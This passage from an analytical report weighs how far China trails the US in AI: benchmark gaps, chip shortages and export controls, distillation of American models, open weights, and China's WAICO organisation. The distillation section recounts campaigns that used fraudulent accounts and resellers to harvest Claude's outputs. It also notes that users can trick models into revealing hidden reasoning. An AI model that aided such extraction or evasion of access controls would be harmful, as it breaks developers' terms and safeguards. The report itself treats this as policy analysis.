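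A percentage of such a rating means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged but turn the 2.7% gap into about 8%. The difference of roughly 40 points is more informative. It implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, a small advantage, but it doesn't measure how many months the Chinese developer needs to catch up.

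Votes also favour work that people can judge quickly. On its release in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites in Arena's tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It did much worse in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that takes a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests of writing software attacks, it never took full control of the target program, while the best models did so in about 20. These preliminary tests covered only hacking, and the two institutes didn't convert the results into a lag in months.

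Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, measures the gap between the top US and Chinese models using LiveBench, which scores models on a range of questions and tasks. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. It fell to 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Phoenix's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, which means DeepSeek's model missed about 14% more points than Anthropic's. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. Scores bunch together as models approach the maximum, so a smaller percentage gap doesn't always mean a shorter lag.

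In July, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index, just below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60. The company released a harder version of the index in the autumn. The new version gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (Raschka, 2026, *AA Intelligence Index*).

By December, the best Chinese model on the revised index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are US models ahead again?"), pointed out that it ranked only twelfth in the world, although it had ranked fourth on the old version. Much of its fall in rank therefore came from the new tests. Qi thought the revision was reasonable because it gives more weight to long, independent work and difficult science, where the older tests may have hidden a gap. These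 abilities also matter most if AI is going to do research.

The choice of index also changes the lag in months. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the old Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on an estimate of its Epoch score. Chinese models were on course to overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch's. The Epoch estimate is probably the better guide to general ability, because the Artificial Analysis index gave more than half its weight to coding and tasks for AI agents and did not adjust for how hard each benchmark was.

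| Measurement | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 onwards | Many benchmarks combined | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford, in Caixin | March 2026 | Votes by users | 2.7% |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Public and private tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in TNW | June 2026 | LiveBench | 6% |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, open-weight models only | 4 to 7 months |
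| scaling01 | July 2026 | Estimated Epoch score of Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Old Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in Phoenix | October 2026 | LiveBench | 3% |
| Revised Artificial Analysis index, in Qi | December 2026 | Work, coding, science and general ability | 47 against 65 points |

### Release dates and unreleased models

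The gap looks smallest just after a Chinese release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 seven days after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded with a report arguing that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* (2026) described the remaining gap as a couple of weeks. But ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that by September, Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind newer American models. An average over several years, like Epoch's, depends less on who released a model last.

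All these figures also leave out models that companies haven't released to the public. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 2026. In April the company gave the model to selected organisations, but not to the public. According to scaling01, its estimated Epoch score was 161, well above Kimi K3's 155.5.

The usual lag is the time since an American model first performed as well as today's best Chinese model. Lag can also be measured forward, as the time China will need to match today's best American model. A forecast by scaling01 had Chinese models matching Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its limited release. Extending the trends of the two fastest Chinese companies instead gave a lag of almost nine months. These forecasts assume that past trends will continue, but they are more relevant than the usual lag to China's decision whether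 to go on alone.

Chinese companies may also hold back models, which would make the real lag shorter, but the effect is probably larger on the American side. American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly before release, and scaling01 thinks this could add another month to the real lag.

### Is the lag stable?

The lag has varied widely around the seven-month average, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. AISI found a shorter lag than in 2025, and the gap in LiveBench scores narrowed. Later in the year, American models pulled ahead on the Artificial Analysis index. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested in late November that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

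If progress speeds up, a constant lag in months can also mean a growing difference in ability. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was about six months behind, which he considered a shorter lag than before, but he added that "the months are denser now".

In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR published an estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half. METR based this on internal research data, test results and interviews with staff. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in the research itself, though it couldn't rule out other causes. Anthropic kept much of the strongest evidence out of the published version, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

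Qi argues that China's fixed delay could become a growing one if better models help their developers build the next ones faster. Chinese companies used to benefit from each American advance, partly by learning from the outputs of better models. American companies now try to stop them from doing so, and increasingly use their own best models for research.

Suppose that China starts seven months behind and both countries have been advancing at the same pace. The US then speeds up to 1.9 times that pace, while China's stays the same. After a year, the US has made 22.8 months of progress at the old pace and China has made 12. China would then need almost 18 more months to reach the level the US has already reached. The usual measure of the lag, which counts the time since the US passed China's current level, would rise only from seven months to about 9.4. It can therefore be slow to show that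 a country is falling behind.

If both countries instead speed up equally, the difference in ability stays the same, but the lag falls to 3.7 months because each month brings more progress. Measured in months, China would appear to be catching up even though it was only keeping pace.

Nobody has shown which of these cases is closer to the truth. METR's estimate covers one American company, and Chinese developers can use AI for research too. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 on a benchmark for writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which is a useful part of that research. But in the same analysis, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year on the Epoch index, compared with about 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. OpenAI was gaining about 14, so the evidence better supports a lead for one company than a general American acceleration.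 Qi accepts that there isn't yet enough evidence of a lasting difference in speed, and notes that limited computing power and diminishing returns could slow the process.

### What Chinese developers think

China's decision would depend on its own view of the gap. In January 2026, leading figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai), including Alibaba's Justin Lin and Zhipu's Tang Jie, said publicly that China had only a slim chance of catching up. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reported that they blamed a lack of resources and US chip export controls. One analyst suggested that they were trying to persuade Beijing to let them buy powerful Nvidia chips. That would give them a reason to exaggerate the gap, although a real chip shortage would also give them a reason to lobby.

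Later estimates of the gap were smaller. DeepSeek put itself three to six months behind the leading models when it introduced V4 in April, as crypto.news' *DeepSeek says its new V4 models trail OpenAI and Google by months* reported. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quoted an estimate of two to three months from Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI research institute at Tsinghua University. He said China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough.

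These estimates have their own biases, since a company launching a model wants to look competitive and China Daily is a state newspaper. Zhang's comments appeared before the revised Artificial Analysis scores and METR's report. Chinese officials may have better information because they can ask companies about models that outsiders haven't seen. If they believe the gap is two months, they will probably want nearly equal terms, but if they share the pessimism expressed in January, a junior role could look more attractive.

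## Evidence on China's means of catching up: chips, distillation and open weights

A government that expects to stay a few months behind can refuse a junior role more easily than one that expects to drop out of the race. How easily China could refuse therefore depends on whether its developers can keep up over the next several years. To keep up, they can get more chips, train on the outputs of American models, and publish their own models so that people elsewhere use and improve them.

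### Why China is short of chips

China has plenty of buildings and electricity for AI. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the US. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's rapid power plant construction could help it narrow the AI gap.

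The gap is wider for the chips themselves. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, which found that the US controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%. That is just over five to one, compared with a little over two to one for data centres of all kinds.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, the country's biggest developer of AI chips. The campus can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI hardware, but it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.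 Comparing single sites exaggerates the national gap if China spreads its chips more widely, but the size of a site matters for training because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly.

Huawei makes fewer chips than America's Nvidia, and each one is less powerful. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies these two differences to estimate that Huawei's total output of compute is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. This isn't quite a comparison between countries, since Nvidia sells to the whole world and Huawei isn't China's only supplier. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and that its Chinese competitor Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 chips. Chinese chips made up 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held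 at least 90% of it before 2023. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China still exceeds supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

One bottleneck is printing the circuits. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines from the Dutch company ASML, which export controls keep out of China. Chinese factories use older machines and print each layer in several passes, which raises costs and spoils many of the chips. Chan said that Chinese factories aimed to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan thought commercial use was probably years away.

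Memory is the other bottleneck. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough for it to keep computing. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and that this will fall to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese memory factories expand. Over the same two years, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives Nvidia about 99 times Huawei's total compute. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM that year, it would have as much memory as Nvidia but only about 11% of the compute, because its chips would deliver a ninth as much per gigabyte.

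Multiplying the 2026 figures gives a gap of about 200 to one, far above Somala and Bye's estimate of 25 to one, probably because the two estimates count Huawei's memory supplies differently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is closer to the higher figure. It concluded that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's.

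SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about China. It conservatively estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. (A wafer is a silicon disc that is cut into chips.) If SMIC gave all its advanced capacity to Huawei, it could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year. But this figure counts only processors, which are of little use for AI without enough memory.

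Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Shilov describes clusters of 15,488 chips joined by optical cables. These systems use more power than comparable American ones, which is less of a problem for China than for most countries. Larger clusters don't solve a shortage of chips, though. In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack circuits vertically to fit more of them on a chip without better printing machines. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip of this kind in 2030.

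### Buying, smuggling and renting

In January 2026, the US Commerce Department began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. Previously, it had presumed it would refuse them, according to *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

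These sales were small compared with what the US could allow. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s in one year would give China more compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. Even at a low price of $20,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only 120,000 H200s.

Smuggling is harder to measure. According to Just Security, a senior American official said in February 2026 that the US believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, which are newer and faster than the H200. Since 2024, American investigators have been examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) describes suspicions that the company diverted chips to China.

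Chinese companies can avoid smuggling chips by renting them in foreign data centres, and some have carried their training data to Southeast Asia by hand. The Russian site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October 2026 that China would have remote access to the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips that year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts calculate such equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed by the H100's. A million H100-equivalents can therefore be less useful than a million real H100s if their memory or connections are slower.

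Renting was legal partly because the older controls applied to shipments of chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries need a licence to receive advanced chips. That requirement did not cover a non-Chinese company that owned the chips and let Chinese customers use them remotely. The rule that BIS (2026) announced in mid-November targeted this gap.

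Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. This is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. Data centres that share their computing work count as one. Data centres already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, or they risk losing future American exports. BIS also restricted chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it sees a risk of diversion, but exempted buyers with American parent companies.

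If the US enforces the rule, the forecast of 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents is probably too high. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. That could be enough to answer users' requests, but it would be a poor way to train a frontier model.

### Training a model and running it

A country can match a rival's model and still benefit much less if it has less compute to run it. If two countries have equally good models but one has five times as much compute to run them, that country can put five times as many copies to work on software, weapons design or AI research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) warns that the extra AI research could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

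China also needs compute to serve people who use its existing models. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported an official estimate of over 700 million generative AI users in China in mid-2026. Chips that serve those users can't train new models at the same time. Chinese developers have therefore put great effort into efficiency. For example, they use designs that activate only part of a model for each piece of text, and they store its weights with fewer digits. Chan said efficiency was much more central to their research than to American companies' work, largely out of necessity.

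Chinese chips are better suited to running models than to training them. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who say that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already handle much of the inference for which companies had wanted H200s. Developers can run DeepSeek's V4 Pro on several kinds of Ascend system with free software. The same analysts are more cautious about the frontier. One of them, Xiang Ligang, pointed to the cost of large training clusters and said that the gap with the best American models "could persist for quite some time", a difficulty that a state newspaper has little reason to exaggerate.

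Training places heavy demands on the software that divides the work among thousands of chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. It predicted that Chinese developers would prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years and would use domestic ones, at a higher cost, when they couldn't get Western ones.

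Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that some training runs now use Chinese chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham examines this and other hardware claims in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If Meituan's claim is true, China can build large models without Nvidia, but it would still need many more chips to train and run them on an American scale.

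Training models is also becoming more like running them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating the attempts takes most of the compute and is much the same work as answering users. Chips that are good at running models could therefore become more useful for training.

### How distillation works

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else has paid for. In the original, technical sense, a weaker model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a stronger one gives to every possible next word. American companies don't reveal the information this requires. Chinese developers instead collect the stronger model's answers and train on the text, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

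CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four uses for those answers:

- New training examples, such as problems with worked solutions.
- Written-out reasoning, which most American companies hide but which users can sometimes trick a model into revealing.
- Cleaning data, by having the stronger model remove errors and duplicates from a training set.
- Grading, in which the stronger model judges the weaker one's attempts during reinforcement learning.

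The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), in which the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic identified the developers from internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, some of which matched senior Moonshot employees' public profiles.

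The table combines Anthropic's counts with Lambert's assumption that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Developer | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Coding, use of tools and computers, image understanding |
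| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding, use of tools |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. These are only the cases the companies detected and chose to publish, so the total is probably larger.

### Does distillation drive Chinese progress?

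CNAS thinks distillation is important to Chinese AI development. It argues that well-funded companies in a very competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help them. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts". Finally, it notes that China's industry for producing expert training data is less developed than that of the US, which suggests that developers get this data from American models.

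Anthropic also says that the rapid progress of these Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models, and that observers wrongly treat this progress as evidence that export controls don't work. Anthropic supports those controls and competes with the companies it accuses, so it has an interest in this interpretation. Its account data may still be accurate, but they measure how much the developers took, not how much their models improved.

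CNAS also overstates the comparison when it says that, even split among the three companies, the tokens would have given each one orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion in an important training set for DeepSeek's R1 model. An equal split would have given each company roughly eight to 21 times as many, which is about one order of magnitude. The actual split was unequal, and DeepSeek took fewer tokens than that training set contained.

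Lambert considers DeepSeek's use of Claude negligible, and thinks a small team was probably responsible. He accepts that Moonshot and MiniMax used Claude enough to improve their models meaningfully. But he doesn't consider distillation crucial to the abilities of Chinese models, and doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect as a number of months. Training on another model's answers can even make a model worse, so using them well takes research. Lambert builds open models and trains them on synthetic data, so he knows the method well but also has a reason to defend it.

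He expects distillation to matter less in future, mainly because of reinforcement learning. A model trained this way has to learn from its own attempts, and Claude's attempts can't replace them. While developing R1, DeepSeek trained a version with reinforcement learning alone, without first giving it another model's reasoning to copy. That version learned to reason, though it was less efficient and its answers were untidier. Claude can still help by writing problems and grading solutions, and Anthropic saw DeepSeek and the others using it for this, among other things.

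Chan takes a similar position. He wants the US to stop the campaigns, but he told Congress that they don't fully explain Chinese progress, because Chinese developers also publish real innovations that American researchers recognise.

China's weak data industry may mean either that its developers depend on American models or that they use them because this is cheaper and easier than hiring experts. In the second case, China could build up its own data industry if it lost access, because it has enough scientists and programmers.

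Epoch AI guessed from patchy evidence that distillation makes compute go several times further, but not ten times. It started from a difference in resources of about ten to one, since Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Part of its evidence came from smaller models distilled from R1, which did almost as well on a mathematics test as models trained with far more compute. The benefit was smaller on difficult science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled version with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored 33.8%.

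If "several" means three, distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage in compute to about 3.3 to one. Losing it would then hurt Chinese developers considerably but not stop them. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, though CNAS is right that nobody can test it properly. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

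Distillation also can't normally take a developer past the model it learns from. Epoch notes that a follower has to wait for the new model, work out how to use it and complete a training run of perhaps three months, while the leader keeps advancing. This is consistent with a lag of several months and could help explain why Chinese models do worse on unfamiliar tests. But CNAS concedes that the same pattern would appear if Chinese developers simply concentrated their limited compute on useful skills such as programming.

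### Can the US cut off distillation?

American developers have tried to identify suspicious patterns of requests, check customers more carefully and share warnings. But each company sees only part of the activity, because a Chinese developer can divide its requests among OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, for example. Cloud companies also promise their customers privacy, which can prevent them from telling a model's developer who is using the model and how.

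In April 2026, a White House memorandum accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale and promised to help companies defend themselves. The same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. Just Security proposes that the US first restrict exports to the three Chinese developers, then sanction individual researchers and resellers, and finally cut the developers off from the American financial system. It acknowledges that China could respond by restricting exports of rare earths, on which American industry depends.

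Lambert thinks that blocking distillation completely is almost impossible as long as companies sell access through an API, and that chip controls would do more. The surest way to prevent distillation is to keep the best models private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The developer then loses revenue from most of its customers, which it might accept for a few months, or for a model that is most valuable for AI research inside the company.

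By late November, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) had described smuggled chips, rented chips and American model outputs as three sources of Chinese progress that Washington and the companies were trying to block at once. A developer that loses access to Claude needs more chips to generate its own training data, while one that can no longer rent chips has more reason to distil American models.

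### What China gains from open weights

Most leading American models are available only through the developer's service or a cloud partner, but many of the best Chinese ones are free to download. A company can adapt a downloaded model to its work and run it on its own computers, without sending data to China or worrying that the developer will cut off access.

This has won Chinese developers many users. Chan told Congress that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that people had built more new models from Chinese ones than from American ones. Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models. Developers in Japan, Africa and Silicon Valley build on Chinese models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. American cloud companies offer models from DeepSeek, Moonshot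 and MiniMax, the three developers that Anthropic accused.

Users of open-weight models supply their own compute, which is particularly useful for a country short of chips. China couldn't serve the whole world from its own data centres, but it doesn't need to when a Japanese company runs Qwen on computers in Japan. Those copies bring China popularity and influence, but they do the company's work, so they don't help China do AI research or defend its networks.

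Publishing also spreads improvements. Z.ai has adopted a method from DeepSeek that reduces the computation needed to process long texts. Chinese developers can train on one another's models, so a skill that one of them takes from Claude can soon reach the rest. Outside programmers also help write the free software that runs V4 Pro on Ascend chips. This makes the chips more useful, because software is one of their main weaknesses.

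China gets this influence without a treaty or a vote. Developers around the world become used to Chinese models and may later buy Chinese cloud services or chips. The models may also spread Beijing's limits on political speech, since some of DeepSeek's requests to Claude seem to have been meant to teach its own model to avoid censored subjects. But the influence is weak, because China can't recall a model or demand anything from its users. It also has no say in how the US develops or uses AI, and a joint project might give it at least a small one.

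The main drawback of publishing models is lost revenue. American companies earn far more from their models, which helps pay for the next generation. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years. Publishing also helps competitors, because American developers can study and copy Chinese methods. A published model can also help criminals or hostile states, who can remove its safeguards.

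These costs could lead Chinese companies to stop publishing their best work. Epoch AI saw signs in April 2026 that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases, as Meta had done in the US. The US can discourage its own companies from using Chinese models, but it can't stop people elsewhere from copying files that are already public. A decision in China is therefore more likely to close the open-weight route than one in Washington.

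### What the three routes are worth to China outside a joint project

Chips look like China's weakest means of catching up over the next two or three years. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in that time, and it reached this view before the November controls. A tighter chip supply lowers China's chance of winning a race, and so lowers the minimum share of a joint project that would leave it better off than racing. But the controls may also make Beijing less willing to trust American promises, which would raise that minimum.

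The longer term is less certain. Chan argued that export controls slow China now but may eventually speed up its chip industry by forcing Chinese companies to buy from one another and improve together. A government that believes this has a reason to delay negotiations until its factories are producing more. Somala and Bye doubt that Huawei will catch up with Nvidia by 2030. But China could improve its bargaining position without matching Nvidia if it had enough chips to remain a serious competitor, unless AI-driven research in the US moved too fast for that to matter.

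Distillation helps China most in the near term, while American companies still sell access to models close to their best. It gives China little chance of winning, but it can keep China's lag to months at a modest cost. Its value will fall if American developers keep their strongest models private for longer, or if models learn mainly from their own attempts. China has few ways to prevent American developers from withholding their models, so it can't rely on distillation in a ten-year plan to go it alone.

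Open weights mainly make second place better for China, which would still have good models of its own, many foreign users and no obligations to the leader. Chan says that Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching AGI first. If so, second place may be worth a lot to them. In the earlier bargaining example, losing the race was worth 10 points. If it were worth 20 to whichever side lost, the laggard's expected value from going alone would rise from 29.6 to 35.2, and the room for a deal would shrink from 12 points to 4. This holds only if the winner leaves the loser free to use what it has, which is much less certain if the winner has AGI.

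A ban on training at home would close all three routes to the frontier. China could still use its chips to run models, but not to train competitive ones. It would have no frontier model to train on the outputs it collected from American models, and no new frontier models to publish. Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP would still allow smaller models, since Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24, or 250 times less. China could keep its factories, engineers and existing open models, but they would become less useful for restarting frontier development with each year that passed without a large training run.

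## What Chinese statements and actions show about rank and trust

China's answer to a junior role would depend partly on how well it could do alone, which its chips and models determine. It would also depend on how much its leaders would mind ranking below the US and how likely they think the US is to break its promises. In the earlier bargaining example, either concern could prevent a deal that would benefit both countries.

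Evidence of China's attitudes to rank and trust comes from speeches, official documents, trade decisions and the organisations it founds. Very little of this evidence directly concerns a junior role.

### How much a speech or an action can reveal

Leaders can say almost anything with few consequences, so a statement is informative only if a government with different intentions would be less likely to make it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that China would accept a junior role on good terms, and then hears Xi Jinping call for equality among nations. Xi would be perhaps 95% likely to give that speech if China would refuse the role and 90% likely if it would accept, because even then it would want support from developing countries and a better offer from Washington. The speech should lower the observer's estimate only to about 29%.

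Actions can reveal more than statements. In a 1997 article on signalling, Fearon described two ways for a government to make its intentions believable. It can do something expensive now that would be pointless if it were bluffing, such as moving an army, or it can put itself in a position where backing down later would hurt it, for example through public embarrassment. Suppose a China that would refuse a junior role is 80% likely to found its own AI organisation, and a China that would accept one is 40% likely to. If China founds such an organisation, an observer who had put the chance of acceptance at 30% should lower it to about 18%. These percentages are invented, and the hard part in practice is judging how much the two likelihoods differ.

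Chinese scholars seldom contradict official policy in public, so when they recommend working with the US, the leadership probably tolerates the idea but may not agree with it.

### Three ways to seek status

Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko, in *Status Seekers* (2010), studied how China and Russia tried to raise their standing after the Cold War. They adapted a theory that psychologists had developed to explain how people in low-ranked groups keep a good opinion of themselves. In their account, a state can choose among three strategies:

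- It can try to join the leading group by adopting that group's rules and habits, which makes sense only if the group admits newcomers.
- It can compete with the leading group where that group claims to be superior. A state is more likely to do this if the group looks closed and its lead looks undeserved or temporary.
- It can try to excel at something else and persuade others to value it. Larson and Shevchenko call this social creativity, and expect it when the group looks closed but its lead looks secure.

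China could join the leading group by taking a junior role in a joint AI project, or it could keep racing against that group. It could also try to lead in something other than frontier models, such as using AI in factories or helping poorer countries adopt it.

Larson and Shevchenko judged that since the mid-1990s China had mostly tried to excel in different areas from the leading powers, by cultivating a reputation as a responsible power and building regional organisations. They also argued that the US could win more cooperation from Beijing by recognising its standing. If so, the title of founder or an office in Shanghai might make it easier for China to accept a small share of the votes, and Washington would give up little by offering either.

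The theory is more useful for sorting evidence than for predicting behaviour, because almost any policy fits at least one of the strategies and a state can follow several at once. Steven Ward objected in 2017 that in the original psychology, joining a higher-status group means that a person leaves one group for another, which a country can't do.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China recently wrote the terms of an international AI organisation itself. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that the founding members signed the agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds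 Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, in a session covered by Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by the business news site Yicai (2026), said China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members.

The most detailed account of WAICO's rules is *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China. Any state can join. A Council makes the decisions and can grant observer status and create working groups. A Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. The table compares these terms with Forethought's plan for a joint project.

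| | WAICO | Forethought's joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training, technical standards, sharing AI tools | Building AGI |
| Membership | Open to any state | Nine founders, then applicants that members don't vote to exclude |
| Decisions | By a Council of members | By equity, with 52% for the US |
| Location | Headquarters in Shanghai | Half the data centres in the US, half in other founding countries |

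Neither SESEC's summary nor Xinhua's report gives the Council's voting rule, which would be the most useful detail for judging what rank China accepts. If each of the 38 members has one vote, China gave itself under 3% of the votes, and its influence would come from hosting the organisation and supplying the technology. If the Council decides by consensus, China has a veto, but so does every other member. A rule that gave China extra votes would suggest that Beijing accepts unequal voting when it is the senior member.

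WAICO's membership reveals more than its known rules. SESEC lists 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but none of the nine countries that Forethought would make founders. Most members have little frontier AI of their own, so China is by far the strongest AI power in WAICO, as the US would be in a joint project.

#### What members get from China

At the conference that followed the signing, Xi presented WAICO as part of a fairer system of global AI governance, according to Caixin Global. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, and said China would help 30 countries use MAZU, its AI system for weather warnings. The text of these promises, published by BRICS Africa Channel, also includes AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

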